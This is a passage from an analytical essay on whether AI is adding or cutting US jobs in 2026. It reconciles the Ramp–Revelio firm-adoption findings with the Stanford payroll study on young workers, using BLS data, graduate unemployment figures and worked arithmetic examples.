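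The cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks has taken a related approach. About 2% of its employees leave each month, and its chief executive, Nikesh Arora, said in an interview quoted by SmarterX that it now replaces them only with people recruited through programming contests. At that rate, the company can replace a fifth or more of its staff in a year without reducing its headcount, but applicants without AI skills lose the chance of a job there.

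The Economist also reports losses beyond the layoffs. Since January 2023, employment has fallen by about 10% in customer service and by roughly 15% among secretaries and administrative assistants. Hiring in professional and business services is about 10% below its 2015 to 2019 average. The Economist writes that the gains appear to more than offset weaker hiring in back offices, but it gives no total for the jobs lost that way.

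The missing total matters because, by a rough calculation, customer service alone has lost nearly 300,000 jobs, more than all the layoffs in the comparison. The United States had almost 3 million customer service representatives at the start of 2023, and that number has fallen by 10%. Adding secretaries, and measuring both occupations against a growing benchmark as The Economist did for the gains, would raise the figure further. AI did not necessarily cause all of these losses, since firms had been moving customer service abroad and online for years. But the same doubt applies to the gains, and treating gains and losses alike would make the net figure much smaller than 800,000.

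Layoff announcements can also exaggerate AI's role. American companies attributed about 16,000 job cuts a month to AI in 2026, according to figures from the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas that The Economist quotes. At that rate, more than half of the 200,000 cuts came in 2026. The increase may mean that AI is replacing more people or that more executives are citing it as the reason for layoffs. SIEPR notes that some of these companies appear to be freeing up cash to spend on AI, or cutting staff they hired during the pandemic.

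### How Smith joined the two arguments

In his Labor Day post on Noahpinion, Noah Smith combined the firm-level study with the national estimate. In his view, Ramp–Revelio provides the clearer evidence at company level, while The Economist shows that the new work is in jobs AI creates directly and in physical trades it cannot yet do. He also notes that the share of Americans aged 25 to 54 who have a job is close to a record high. Since tariffs and the war with Iran should have hurt employment, Smith suggests that AI may be offsetting their effects.

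The two sources concern different kinds of spending, so evidence for one effect is not evidence for the other. The Ramp–Revelio gains came from small firms buying software, while the data-centre jobs come from companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on buildings and equipment. The data-centre effect could be real even if the Ramp–Revelio gains were entirely due to selection. Smith recognises part of the problem, noting that the evidence on firms counts "number of companies" rather than "number of jobs".

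The employment rate at ages 25 to 54 is good evidence against widespread job loss, but it leaves out most of the 22- to 25-year-olds in the Stanford study. Smith also says in the Noahpinion post that it is extremely hard to find occupations in which AI has replaced many people. He gives the example of translators, whose numbers have held up since 2022. But the Economist article he quotes at length reports the falls in customer service and secretarial work, which his post does not mention.

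The post also cites Hartley and colleagues, who found that workers in more exposed jobs, and those who use AI for more of the day, are more afraid that it will replace them, but found no correlation between exposure and actual job loss. This fits well with several studies' finding that AI-related declines come through hiring, because a survey of job losses covers only people who already had jobs.

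That evening, Semafor summarised the debate under a headline saying that AI was not yet driving US job losses. It cited Smith's remark about occupations, The Economist's figure of one million, and a Wall Street Journal report that workers without degrees were enjoying an exceptionally good job market despite a lull in white-collar hiring. It did not mention the Ramp–Revelio study. The headline is more cautious than The Economist's "boom", but gains elsewhere could still be hiding AI-related losses in the figures behind it.

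### What the monthly jobs figures show

Strong payroll figures prompted these articles. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported on 4 September that employers had added 162,000 jobs in August, when economists had expected 56,000. Unemployment was 4.1%, lower than in almost 90% of months over the past half-century, according to The Economist's calculations.

Little of the August gain had an obvious link to AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Payroll employment rose 162,000 in August 2026* (2026) shows that restaurants and bars added 59,000 jobs and local schools 42,000, together more than 60% of the total. The gain in schools largely reversed a drop in July. Manufacturing, where a data-centre boom might show up, added 16,000. The information sector lost 23,000, including 8,000 in the industry that covers data processing and web hosting. One month's figures are not enough to rule out a data-centre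 boom or to show that AI creates jobs.

July had looked much weaker. The bureau first reported a loss of 23,000 jobs, then revised that to a gain of 21,000 in the August report, as Fox Business' *Job growth rebounded in August with solid gains* (2026) noted. It has since revised July again, and three-month averages in the October edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) imply a loss of about 9,000.

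| Month in 2026 | First estimate | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| July | −23,000 | About −9,000 |
| August | +162,000 | +186,000 |
| September and October together | +194,000 | +147,000 |
| November | −6,000 | −6,000 |

The bureau revises each month's figure twice as more employers send in their records. It revised August's gain down to 133,000, then up to 186,000. By the bureau's standard, a monthly change must be about 122,000 to be statistically significant, so the July and November figures can't be distinguished from no change. Averages over several months are more reliable. *Hiring rebounded in August, but long-term unemployment continued to rise* (Gould, 2026) used the first August report to calculate an average gain of 71,000 a month from June to August. With all the later revisions, that average is 69,000. From September to November, the average was 47,000.

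The bureau also corrects its employment total once a year against nearly complete tax records. The corrections for 2024 and 2025 removed 598,000 and 898,000 jobs, as Sheehan (2026) reported in *March 2026 preliminary benchmark revision for US payrolls -79,000*. The preliminary correction for March 2026 removes only 79,000, so recent totals should be more accurate. Still, the 2025 correction was nearly as large as the effect The Economist attributes to AI.

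The November report, published on 4 December, showed that employers cut 6,000 jobs when economists had expected them to add 90,000. Revisions also lowered the job figures for September and October by 78,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment fell to 4.0%, but mainly because people left the labour force, which shrank by 178,000 in the month and by 1 million over the year.

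This weakens low unemployment as evidence of a jobs boom, because when fewer people want work, unemployment can stay low even if employers create hardly any jobs. Rainey (2026), *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, quotes economists who disagree about the same report. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong" because nearly everyone who wants a job has one. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak" and described an economy with little hiring and little firing. Andrew Husby of BNP Paribas expects job growth to stay slow while productivity contributes more to economic growth.

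Wage data help somewhat in choosing between these readings. Hourly wages rose 3% over the year, while inflation was 3.7%. If AI had set off a broad boom in demand for workers, employers across the economy should be raising pay faster than that. The big increases are in the trades that build and equip data centres, which suggests a strong but narrow boom. Rainey reports that in November investment in AI helped manufacturing add 13,000 jobs, and that construction added 8,000.

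Hiring in professional and business services was well below its old level, but the sector still added 269,000 jobs between October 2025 and October 2026, presumably because fewer people were leaving. Gould warns, however, that new entrants and people without work cannot find jobs, and that long-term unemployment has been rising steadily.

National totals are in any case too coarse to test the estimate of a million. A million is 0.6% of the 164 million Americans in work. If that many more people had been unemployed and looking for a job in October, the unemployment rate would have been 4.7% instead of 4.1%. Interest rates, immigration and retirement can all move the rate by that much. The figures do rule out the kind of collapse Amodei warned of, at least so far.

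### Unemployment among graduates

The Economist reports that young workers are holding up well, because the gap between the unemployment rate at ages 20 to 24 and the overall rate is close to its lowest in decades. But that age group mixes graduates with people who left education at 18. Its unemployment rate can look healthy if a strong job market for electricians and waiters offsets a weak one for junior analysts.

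Recent graduates have done worse. Their unemployment rate reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to New York Federal Reserve figures that SIEPR cites. The rate for all graduates aged 25 and over was 2.6% in October. This gap suggests that the difficulty is in starting a career, though new graduates have always had higher unemployment than established ones. Fairlie and Wu found that recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly compared with that of other groups, which is a reason not to attribute the whole increase to AI.

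Unemployment has not risen faster in exposed occupations either. SIEPR reports that the unemployment rate has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. This is good evidence against mass layoffs of office workers, but weaker evidence about beginners. The official survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so those who have never worked belong to no exposure group. There were 778,000 of these new entrants in October, or 11% of the unemployed.

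### A stable mix of occupations

Researchers at Brookings and the Budget Lab at Yale looked for AI's effects in the mix of jobs rather than the total number. If AI were replacing office workers on a large scale, the share of Americans in occupations exposed to AI should fall even while total employment grew. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now* reports that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure barely changed over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The share of unemployed people who came from exposed jobs didn't rise either.

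The occupational mix had changed slightly faster than it did when computers and the internet arrived, but the faster change began before ChatGPT was released. The researchers say their method would show widespread disruption but could miss a small effect that was just beginning.

Their comparison helps in judging the other estimates, because most of them describe effects of about that size. If a million people moved from clerical jobs into engineering, they would be 0.6% of American workers. That shift would be hard to see in broad employment shares, which change every year anyway, though it would matter a great deal to the people involved. The analysis also dates from October 2025, when businesses had hardly begun to use AI agents that can work for hours without supervision, so it provides evidence about the first three years but little about 2026.

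### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, a research group that studies careers and job adverts, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, published a much gloomier figure. Their report, *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if white-collar employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) puts actual employment at about 31.9 million, compared with a projected figure of about 33.4 million.

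This figure measures jobs below trend, and it has the same weakness as a measure of jobs above trend. It does not by itself show that AI caused any of the gap, and the researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree may explain part of it. The figure also depends heavily on the projected growth rate for white-collar employment. Lowering that rate by about two thirds of a percentage point for each year after 2019 would eliminate the shortfall, and an ageing population could account for some of that slower growth.

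The report's other main finding, which doesn't rely on a projection, is that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. A shortage of workers alone cannot easily explain this difference. But April 2023 came soon after the pandemic hiring spree, so some of the white-collar decline may be a return to normal.

The Burning Glass Institute thus supplied evidence for both sides within three months, since its chief economist, Levanon, produced the estimate of about a million "AI jobs". Both figures can be right because one counts a particular kind of job and the other measures a shortfall in the total.

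White-collar employment has fallen from about 32.6 million in April 2023 to 31.9 million now. If all of Levanon's million AI jobs were white-collar and had appeared since April 2023, other white-collar employment would have fallen by 1.7 million, to 30.9 million, and the AI jobs would have made up for more than half of that loss. In practice, some of the AI jobs existed before April 2023, and many of the people in them would otherwise have had a different white-collar job.

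The figure of one million may also be too high for this comparison. Levanon puts AI jobs at roughly 1% of professional jobs, which gives a million only if there are 100 million professional jobs, or about 60% of all employment. The group in the November report is much narrower, at 31.9 million, and 1% of that would be about 320,000.

The Economist's own figure of a million jobs is compatible with the shortfall for other reasons. Its 320,000 jobs in construction and manufacturing are mostly outside white-collar work, so they are part of the 4.4 million jobs added in the rest of the economy. Its 730,000 professional jobs are measured against a different trend from the one used to calculate the shortfall. Suppose professional employment starts at 100 and reaches 106, when it would have reached 112 on its old path, while engineering goes from 100 to 115. Engineering is then well above the trend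 for professionals, even though professional employment as a whole is well below its former path.

The November report comes closest to the dispute over entry-level work when it explains the shortfall. Its researchers write that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place", a loss that a count of layoffs leaves out. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job adverts in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average for 2021 to 2026. Irwin and Brown report that the share hardly changed across the broader economy.

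## Whether both findings can be true

The finding that small firms employed more junior staff after buying AI can be true even if hiring of young people is weak across the country. The Ramp–Revelio and Stanford results could both be true if they describe different people, make different comparisons or cover different firms, or if AI adopters grew by taking work from competitors. Simple arithmetic shows that each explanation is possible, but some have much stronger evidence than others.

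### Entry-level jobs and young workers

Kharazian and colleagues report that workers in jobs Revelio grades as entry-level make up 50% of staff at the average firm that never adopted AI and 42% at the average adopter. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample. Unless the firms in the Ramp–Revelio study have unusually young staff, most of their entry-level workers are over 25, so the number of entry-level workers can rise while the number of young workers falls.

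Suppose a group of heavy adopters has 1,000 entry-level workers, of whom 250 are aged 22 to 25. If entry-level headcount grows 12%, to 1,120, while the number of young workers falls 13%, to about 218, the number of older entry-level workers must rise from 750 to about 902, or 20%. The study does not report ages, so it cannot rule this out. But it would be surprising, and Kharazian expects the opposite: that these firms look for recent graduates.

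A hiring slowdown also affects the two counts differently, because people leave the Stanford age group when they turn 26, even if they stay in the same job. For example, an accounting firm might have 20 entry-level staff, including two people of each age from 22 to 25. In a normal year it promotes two older juniors and hires two 22-year-olds. If it promotes and hires nobody one year, and nobody leaves, it still has 20 entry-level workers. But its two 25-year-olds have turned 26, so its early-career employment has fallen from eight to six, or by 25%.

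In *Looking for the Ladder*, published by the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that this kind of ageing could produce the Stanford pattern without AI, because hiring slowed most in exposed occupations. They also find that, in the most exposed occupations, adverts for junior jobs have fallen no more than adverts for senior ones since spring 2022, and stabilised sooner. That would fit the number of young workers falling while the number of workers in junior jobs held up. But in Simon's 2025 analysis of Revelio's adverts, junior adverts fell most in exposed roles while senior adverts increased.

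The difference between age and grade may also have contributed to the dispute over remote work, but it is unlikely to be the main reason that the Ramp–Revelio and Stanford results differ. The Harvard study used the same two Revelio grades as Kharazian and colleagues and found that entry-level employment fell at firms recruiting AI integrators. Bagnoli and colleagues found falls in both grades at large firms. A count by grade can therefore detect a decline in junior work, even though it includes many people over 25.

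### Growth of the firm and shifts within it

The Stanford estimate of 13% excludes any growth common to a firm's young staff in all occupations. The Ramp–Revelio estimate of 12% measures growth in a firm's junior staff as a whole. One firm can therefore show both patterns, even if the two studies count the same people.

A hypothetical firm has 100 junior workers in exposed jobs, such as coding and customer service, and 100 in other junior jobs when it buys AI. Two years later it has 106 and 118, while a similar firm without AI still has 200 junior workers in total. The adopter now has 224 junior workers, 12% more than the similar firm. But its exposed jobs are 10% below where they would be if they had grown as fast as its other junior jobs (106 ÷ 118 ≈ 0.90). Both figures can be correct even if nobody lost a job.

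The same reasoning works for the two headline figures. Let *J* be the growth in all junior jobs, *R* the change in exposed jobs relative to the others, and *s* the exposed share of junior jobs at the start. Then

growth in other junior jobs = (1 + *J*) ÷ (1 + *sR*) − 1.

If junior jobs grow by 12% overall, exposed jobs fall by 13% relative to other junior jobs, and half of junior jobs are exposed at the start, then other junior jobs grow by about 20% and exposed ones by about 4%. At the same rates, exposed jobs would shrink only if they made up less than about a fifth of junior jobs at the start.

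This shows that the figures are compatible, but heavy adopters do not seem to have followed this pattern. If they had, exposed jobs should have become a smaller share of their staff. Kharazian and colleagues found that the share of entry-level engineers changed by only 0.02 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.74 to 0.77. If these engineers made up a tenth of staff, falling 10% behind everyone else would have cut their share by about 0.9 points, which is outside the interval. If they made up a twentieth, the cut would have been about 0.5 points, which the interval does not rule out.

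Customer service is another highly exposed occupation. Its share of staff at heavy adopters rose by 0.50 points, but the rise is not quite statistically significant, and heavy adopters were already diverging from the comparison firms on this measure before adoption. At light adopters, the customer service share fell by 0.27 points, which is narrowly significant, and the entry-level share fell too. If AI is shifting work away from exposed junior jobs within firms, there is more sign of it in the Ramp–Revelio data at light adopters, which employ far more people. Neither fall is strong evidence, because the study tested many outcomes and a few would appear significant by chance.

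Other research suggests that growth at one level can hide a decline at another. Johnston and Makridis found that employment rose in the industries and states most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford discussed this result in November 2025, seven months before the Ramp–Revelio study came out. They noted that industry trends may differ from occupational trends if firms invest or become more productive in ways that raise their overall demand for labour, so employers could grow while their exposed occupations fell behind.

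This explanation works for the 13% figure but not for the newer 19%, because the newer figure doesn't remove firm-wide growth. If firms with many exposed jobs had grown quickly after buying AI, their growth would have raised employment in exposed occupations and narrowed the 19% gap, but the gap widened. The 19% figure and growth at heavy adopters can both be true only if those firms are too few or too small to affect the total, or if they gave most of their new jobs to people over 25.

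### Small firms that grow and larger ones that shrink

A hypothetical economy has 500,000 junior jobs, 10,000 of them at heavy adopters. The heavy adopters increase their junior staff by 12%, to 11,200. All other firms cut theirs by 2%, from 490,000 to 480,200. Total junior employment falls by 1.7%, to 491,400, even though every heavy adopter may have grown. The heavy adopters' growth would offset the 2% fall elsewhere only if they employed at least one in seven junior workers at the start.

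Heavy adopters employ roughly 16,000 of the about 1.46 million entry-level workers in the Ramp–Revelio sample, or 1.1%. A fall of 0.14% at the other firms would be enough to cancel a 12% gain at the heavy adopters. Whether or not AI caused the heavy adopters' growth, it could not noticeably change a national total.

The Stanford study also samples a different mix of employers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that, compared with the wider economy, their sample overrepresents large firms and includes few with under ten employees. It also overrepresents manufacturing and wholesale trade. Heavy adopters in the Ramp–Revelio study are mostly small firms in information, finance or professional services.

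Regional figures from the payroll data fit this account. Early-career employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 21% in the West and 13% in the Northeast between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South. If growth at AI-buying firms were large enough to lift the job market around them, the West should have done relatively well, because California's technology companies readily use AI. Growth at small adopters did not make up for the West's larger decline in the payroll sample, whatever caused that decline.

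Differences between firms are the best-supported explanation, because the firms in the two samples hardly overlap in size and the heavy adopters employ few people. But these differences do not explain why small adopters would add junior staff while larger employers hired fewer. Small firms may use AI to expand while large ones use it to save on staff. AI may also have had little to do with either change, for example if investors were funding start-ups while large companies were cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic.

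If small firms grew *because* they spent heavily on AI, and larger firms respond in the same way, the national figures should improve as heavy spending spreads. Instead, the Stanford gap has so far kept widening, even in a year when AI spending rose sharply. But one year is a short test, because the Ramp–Revelio gains were small until about six months after adoption, and many large firms have only recently started spending heavily.

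### Jobs taken from competitors

An AI adopter can also grow by taking customers from other firms. Suppose two agencies in the same city each employ 20 people and share the market for company websites. One starts using AI, cuts its prices and wins a quarter of its rival's customers. It hires two people to serve them, and the rival lays off five. The adopter has grown by 10%, but the two agencies together have three fewer jobs.

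Comparing the two firms makes the adopter's gain look even larger. The adopter grew from 20 to 22 jobs and its rival shrank from 20 to 15, so difference-in-differences estimates an effect of seven jobs, although the adopter added only two. The method assumes that one firm's adoption does not affect other firms. Kharazian and colleagues compare adopters with similar firms that had not yet bought AI, and some of those firms may well be the adopters' competitors.

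Economists have seen this pattern with industrial robots. In *Competing with Robots* (2020), Daron Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Pascual Restrepo studied 55,390 French manufacturers. The 598 that adopted robots between 2010 and 2015 were about 1% of the firms but employed about a fifth of the workers. Hours worked grew 10.9% more at adopters than at other firms. But competitors shrank, and a 20-percentage-point rise in an industry's robot adoption was associated with a 3.2% fall in its total employment.

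A rough calculation shows how these figures fit together. If firms with a fifth of an industry's jobs grow by 5% while the rest shrink by 5%, the adopters end up almost 11% ahead of the other firms, but the industry loses about 3% of its jobs. About half of the adopters' lead comes from their competitors' job losses. Someone could therefore conclude that robots create jobs by looking only at the adopters, or that they destroy jobs by looking only at the industry total.

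The French result is a good reason not to treat growth at AI adopters as growth in the economy, but its numbers do not apply to the Ramp–Revelio sample. The French robot buyers were large enough to reshape their industries, while heavy AI adopters employ just under 2% of the workers in the Ramp–Revelio sample. If all of their roughly 4,500 extra jobs were taken from other firms in the sample, those firms would lose about 0.2% of their staff. Even if competitors lost three jobs for each one the adopters gained, the loss would be just over 0.5%. Competition from these firms therefore cannot explain a gap of 13% or 19% among young workers, although it could inflate the 12% estimate if the comparison firms include direct rivals.

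Competitors can also catch up faster with AI than with robots. A factory may need years and a large investment to match a rival's robots, but an agency can buy the same AI subscription as a rival within a day. Any advantage from buying first may therefore be short-lived, unless the hard part is learning to use the software, as Kharazian and colleagues suggest. The effect on junior workers may also differ. Production workers became a smaller share of staff at the French robot adopters, while entry-level workers became a slightly larger share at the heavy AI adopters.

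The number of entry-level jobs could still fall if work moves from light adopters of AI to heavy ones. By the Ramp–Revelio estimates, the average heavy adopter gained 2.7 workers, of whom about 1.2, or 44%, were entry-level. At light adopters, entry-level workers hold about 52% of all jobs. If 100 jobs moved from light adopters to heavy ones in these proportions, there would be about eight fewer entry-level jobs, with no change in the total.

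New companies could have a larger effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that Americans are filing many more applications to start businesses than before the pandemic, and cite recent evidence that start-ups built around AI have smaller, more technical and more senior teams. If such companies take work from large employers, they may not replace the junior jobs those employers cut. But the researchers also say that some young people missing from their payroll sample may have found work at firms outside it. Their results are similar when firms can enter and leave the sample, but ADP's clients may not represent new businesses well.

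To measure jobs taken from competitors, researchers would need to track every firm in a market, as the French study did. They could compare total employment in industries or cities where many firms adopted AI heavily with total employment in similar ones where few did, including jobs at firms that never bought AI. Kharazian and colleagues have not published such results.

### What the two teams say about each other

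Kharazian and colleagues describe the Stanford study as "the most direct evidence to date" on the labour market as a whole. They object to its use of exposure scores instead of firms' actual AI spending, which their own paper uses. But they summarise the Stanford result as a 16% decline in young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations, without saying that the decline is relative to other occupations. This omission makes the two findings look more contradictory than they are.

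Kharazian was blunter in the June letter published by Ramp, dismissing earlier research as "guesses, surveys, AI exposure scores, and self-interested punditry". Kharazian also wrote that a recent Stanford paper had described business spending as the ideal data and cited Ramp's specifically, but did not name the paper. The closest match is Chandar's October 2025 essay, which lists spending data only as one promising option alongside counts of tokens, users and conversations.

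The Stanford team has not discussed the 10% or 12% estimates in its papers, but in August 2026 Brynjolfsson and colleagues listed the Ramp–Revelio paper among a growing number of studies with "a range of results". Besides anticipation, they warn of other problems in comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't: firms choose whether to adopt, researchers measure adoption poorly, and one firm's adoption can affect others. They call for research on how to reconcile studies of adoption with studies based on exposure to AI.

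Simon, one of the three Ramp–Revelio authors, comes closest to addressing both findings directly. In the interview summarised by Revelio Labs, Simon accepts that demand for exposed occupations is falling while firms that adopt AI are growing. Simon also co-wrote the paper by Morgan Frank and colleagues, which presents evidence that the trouble in exposed occupations began before ChatGPT's release.

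Economists elsewhere at Stanford seem to see no conflict either. The SIEPR brief cites the 10% growth as evidence that AI has had little effect on total employment so far, and the payroll study as evidence that it may be hurting new graduates.

### What would be a real contradiction

The findings would contradict each other if they showed opposite results for the same workers at the same kind of firm, measured against the same comparison group. For example, payroll records might show that heavy AI adopters had fewer entry-level workers than similar firms without AI, while online profiles showed that they had more. One of the two sources would then have to be wrong. No one has published a comparison that tests this.

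The two findings' explanations could also conflict even if both sets of figures were correct. If AI is the reason young workers are falling behind in exposed jobs, the gap should widen more at firms after they adopt AI than at similar firms that haven't adopted it. If the gap is just as wide at firms that don't use AI, something else is probably responsible, unless those firms are holding back hiring because they expect to use AI soon.

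Researchers could find out by combining payroll records that include age and occupation with each employer's AI spending. They could then measure two changes after a firm starts buying AI, relative to similar firms that have not yet bought it. The table shows how to interpret the main combinations of these changes.

| All workers aged 22 to 25 at the firm | Those in exposed jobs, relative to other young workers there | Interpretation |
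|---|---|---|
| Increase | Fall behind | Both patterns occur at the same firms |
| Increase | Keep pace | Growth extends to young workers, and AI buyers do not explain the Stanford gap |
| Decrease | Fall behind | Any growth in entry-level jobs went to people over 25 |

The results would need to cover small and large firms separately and count jobs as well as firms. Otherwise, growth at many start-ups could again hide job cuts at a few large employers.

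ADP could add each client's AI spending from Ramp's current data to its own records before removing the names, but this would probably not be enough, because there might be too few young workers to study. The 1,664 heavy adopters employ about 44,000 people. If 7% of them are aged 22 to 25, as in the payroll sample, and ADP handles pay for one in six, the linked data would include only about 500 young workers at heavy adopters. Dividing them between exposed and unexposed occupations would leave the results very uncertain.

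The Stanford team says the ideal dataset would cover every job in the country, be updated often, and record each worker's age and occupation. Researchers could answer most of the questions here if such records also included AI spending, but no American dataset has all of this yet.

Kharazian and colleagues could run a partial test now, because Revelio's job histories include detailed occupation codes. They could divide each firm's entry-level jobs by AI exposure and check whether the most exposed ones fell behind after adoption. They could also use graduation dates, where profiles list them, to estimate which workers are in their early twenties. The test would still rely on online profiles, but it would show whether heavy adopters are growing despite the Stanford pattern or do not have that pattern at all.
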